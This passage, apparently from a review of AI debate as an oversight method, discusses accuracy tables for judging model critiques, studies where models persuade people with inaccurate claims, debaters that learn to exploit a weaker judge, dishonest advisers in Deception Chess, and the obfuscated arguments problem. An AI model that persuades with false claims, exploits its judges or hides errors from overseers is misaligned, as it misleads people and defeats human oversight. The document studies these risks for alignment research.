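|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering alone | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Model answering alone | 46.1% | 63.3% | 52.3% | 65.6% |
| People judging the model's answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| People judging its critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| People judging its critiques of critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

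People's accuracy rose most when they saw the model's answers, and with those alone they already did better than the model. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three of the table's four columns and lowered it in the fourth. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered it in three columns and raised it in one. Most of these changes are one to three questions, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that each further stage makes judging easier.

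Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The always-wrong questions matter for nested beliefs, because models that take the same shortcut will all give the same wrong answer. In a separate test with no human judges, Qwen2.5-14B read two answers and gave its own. When both were wrong, it gave the right answer only 1.1% of the time. People may be better at this, but a judge who reads two wrong answers and two critiques that accept them has little reason to look further.

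### Persuasive and dishonest advisers

A model might win a debate by being persuasive instead of right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models and people tried to change participants' views on UK policy. Models shifted those views by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

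Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell the two apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

However, nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and changing one's mind about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake. When a model had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Debate experiments usually have word limits too, which may remove some of the same advantage.

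Khan and colleagues found that, with model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped its opponent. But the debaters had to support their arguments with quotations that a program could verify, and Khan and colleagues warn that without this requirement a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker model judge. The judge became more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit its weaknesses.

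A judge who has the cake story can check a quotation about Ben against it, but a claim such as "Ben must have guessed why Carol was smiling" is harder to check because it depends on interpretation. A persuasive model might get the judge to accept such a claim.

In an informal 2023 experiment called Deception Chess, volunteers tested dishonest advice on a strategic problem. The organiser ran only two games. In each, a weaker player faced a computer and took advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose.

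The player in the first game won, although he thought it 70% likely that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The dishonest advisers had suggested mostly good moves early on to gain his trust. At one point, he chose a dishonest adviser's move over the honest adviser's, and it turned out to be the better move.

The player in the second game was a beginner with much stronger advisers. He lost after he ran short of time and followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, even though the honest adviser called it a terrible blunder. The computer took his queen on the next move. He had also been confused about chess notation, which could have lost him the game even with honest advice.

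One win and one loss, with different players and opponents, can't establish how well people choose between advisers. But the second game illustrates what Irving's method could add. The honest adviser struggled to justify his advice in general terms. Under Irving's rules, he could have shown the computer's reply on a board, where even a beginner could see a queen being captured.

### When no single step decides the argument

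Debate works only if the honest side can find the mistake. Suppose a model claims that 8,633 is prime and supports this with ten smaller claims: that it has no divisor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 92, just below its square root. Nine of these claims are true, but the one covering 81 to 90 is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97. An opponent can easily find the false claim for a number this small. For a number with hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it isn't prime, but finding a divisor may be too hard for either model. The opponent then knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell the judge which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

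*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the opponent's task. One model, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to pick out the false one. In the example with a very large number, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, which implies that about one of them is false. To defend its argument, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but it doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it can't win just by making the error hard to find.

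This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters. Human judges would still need to know how to use the estimates, since an argument that depends on ten claims, each of which looks 90% likely, can easily seem strong even when the claims are unlikely to all be true.

The problem is unlikely to arise with short stories about a cake, because one or two sentences usually settle who saw what. It could arise when a model claims to have found the best deal in a negotiation, because there may be a better deal that neither debater can find.
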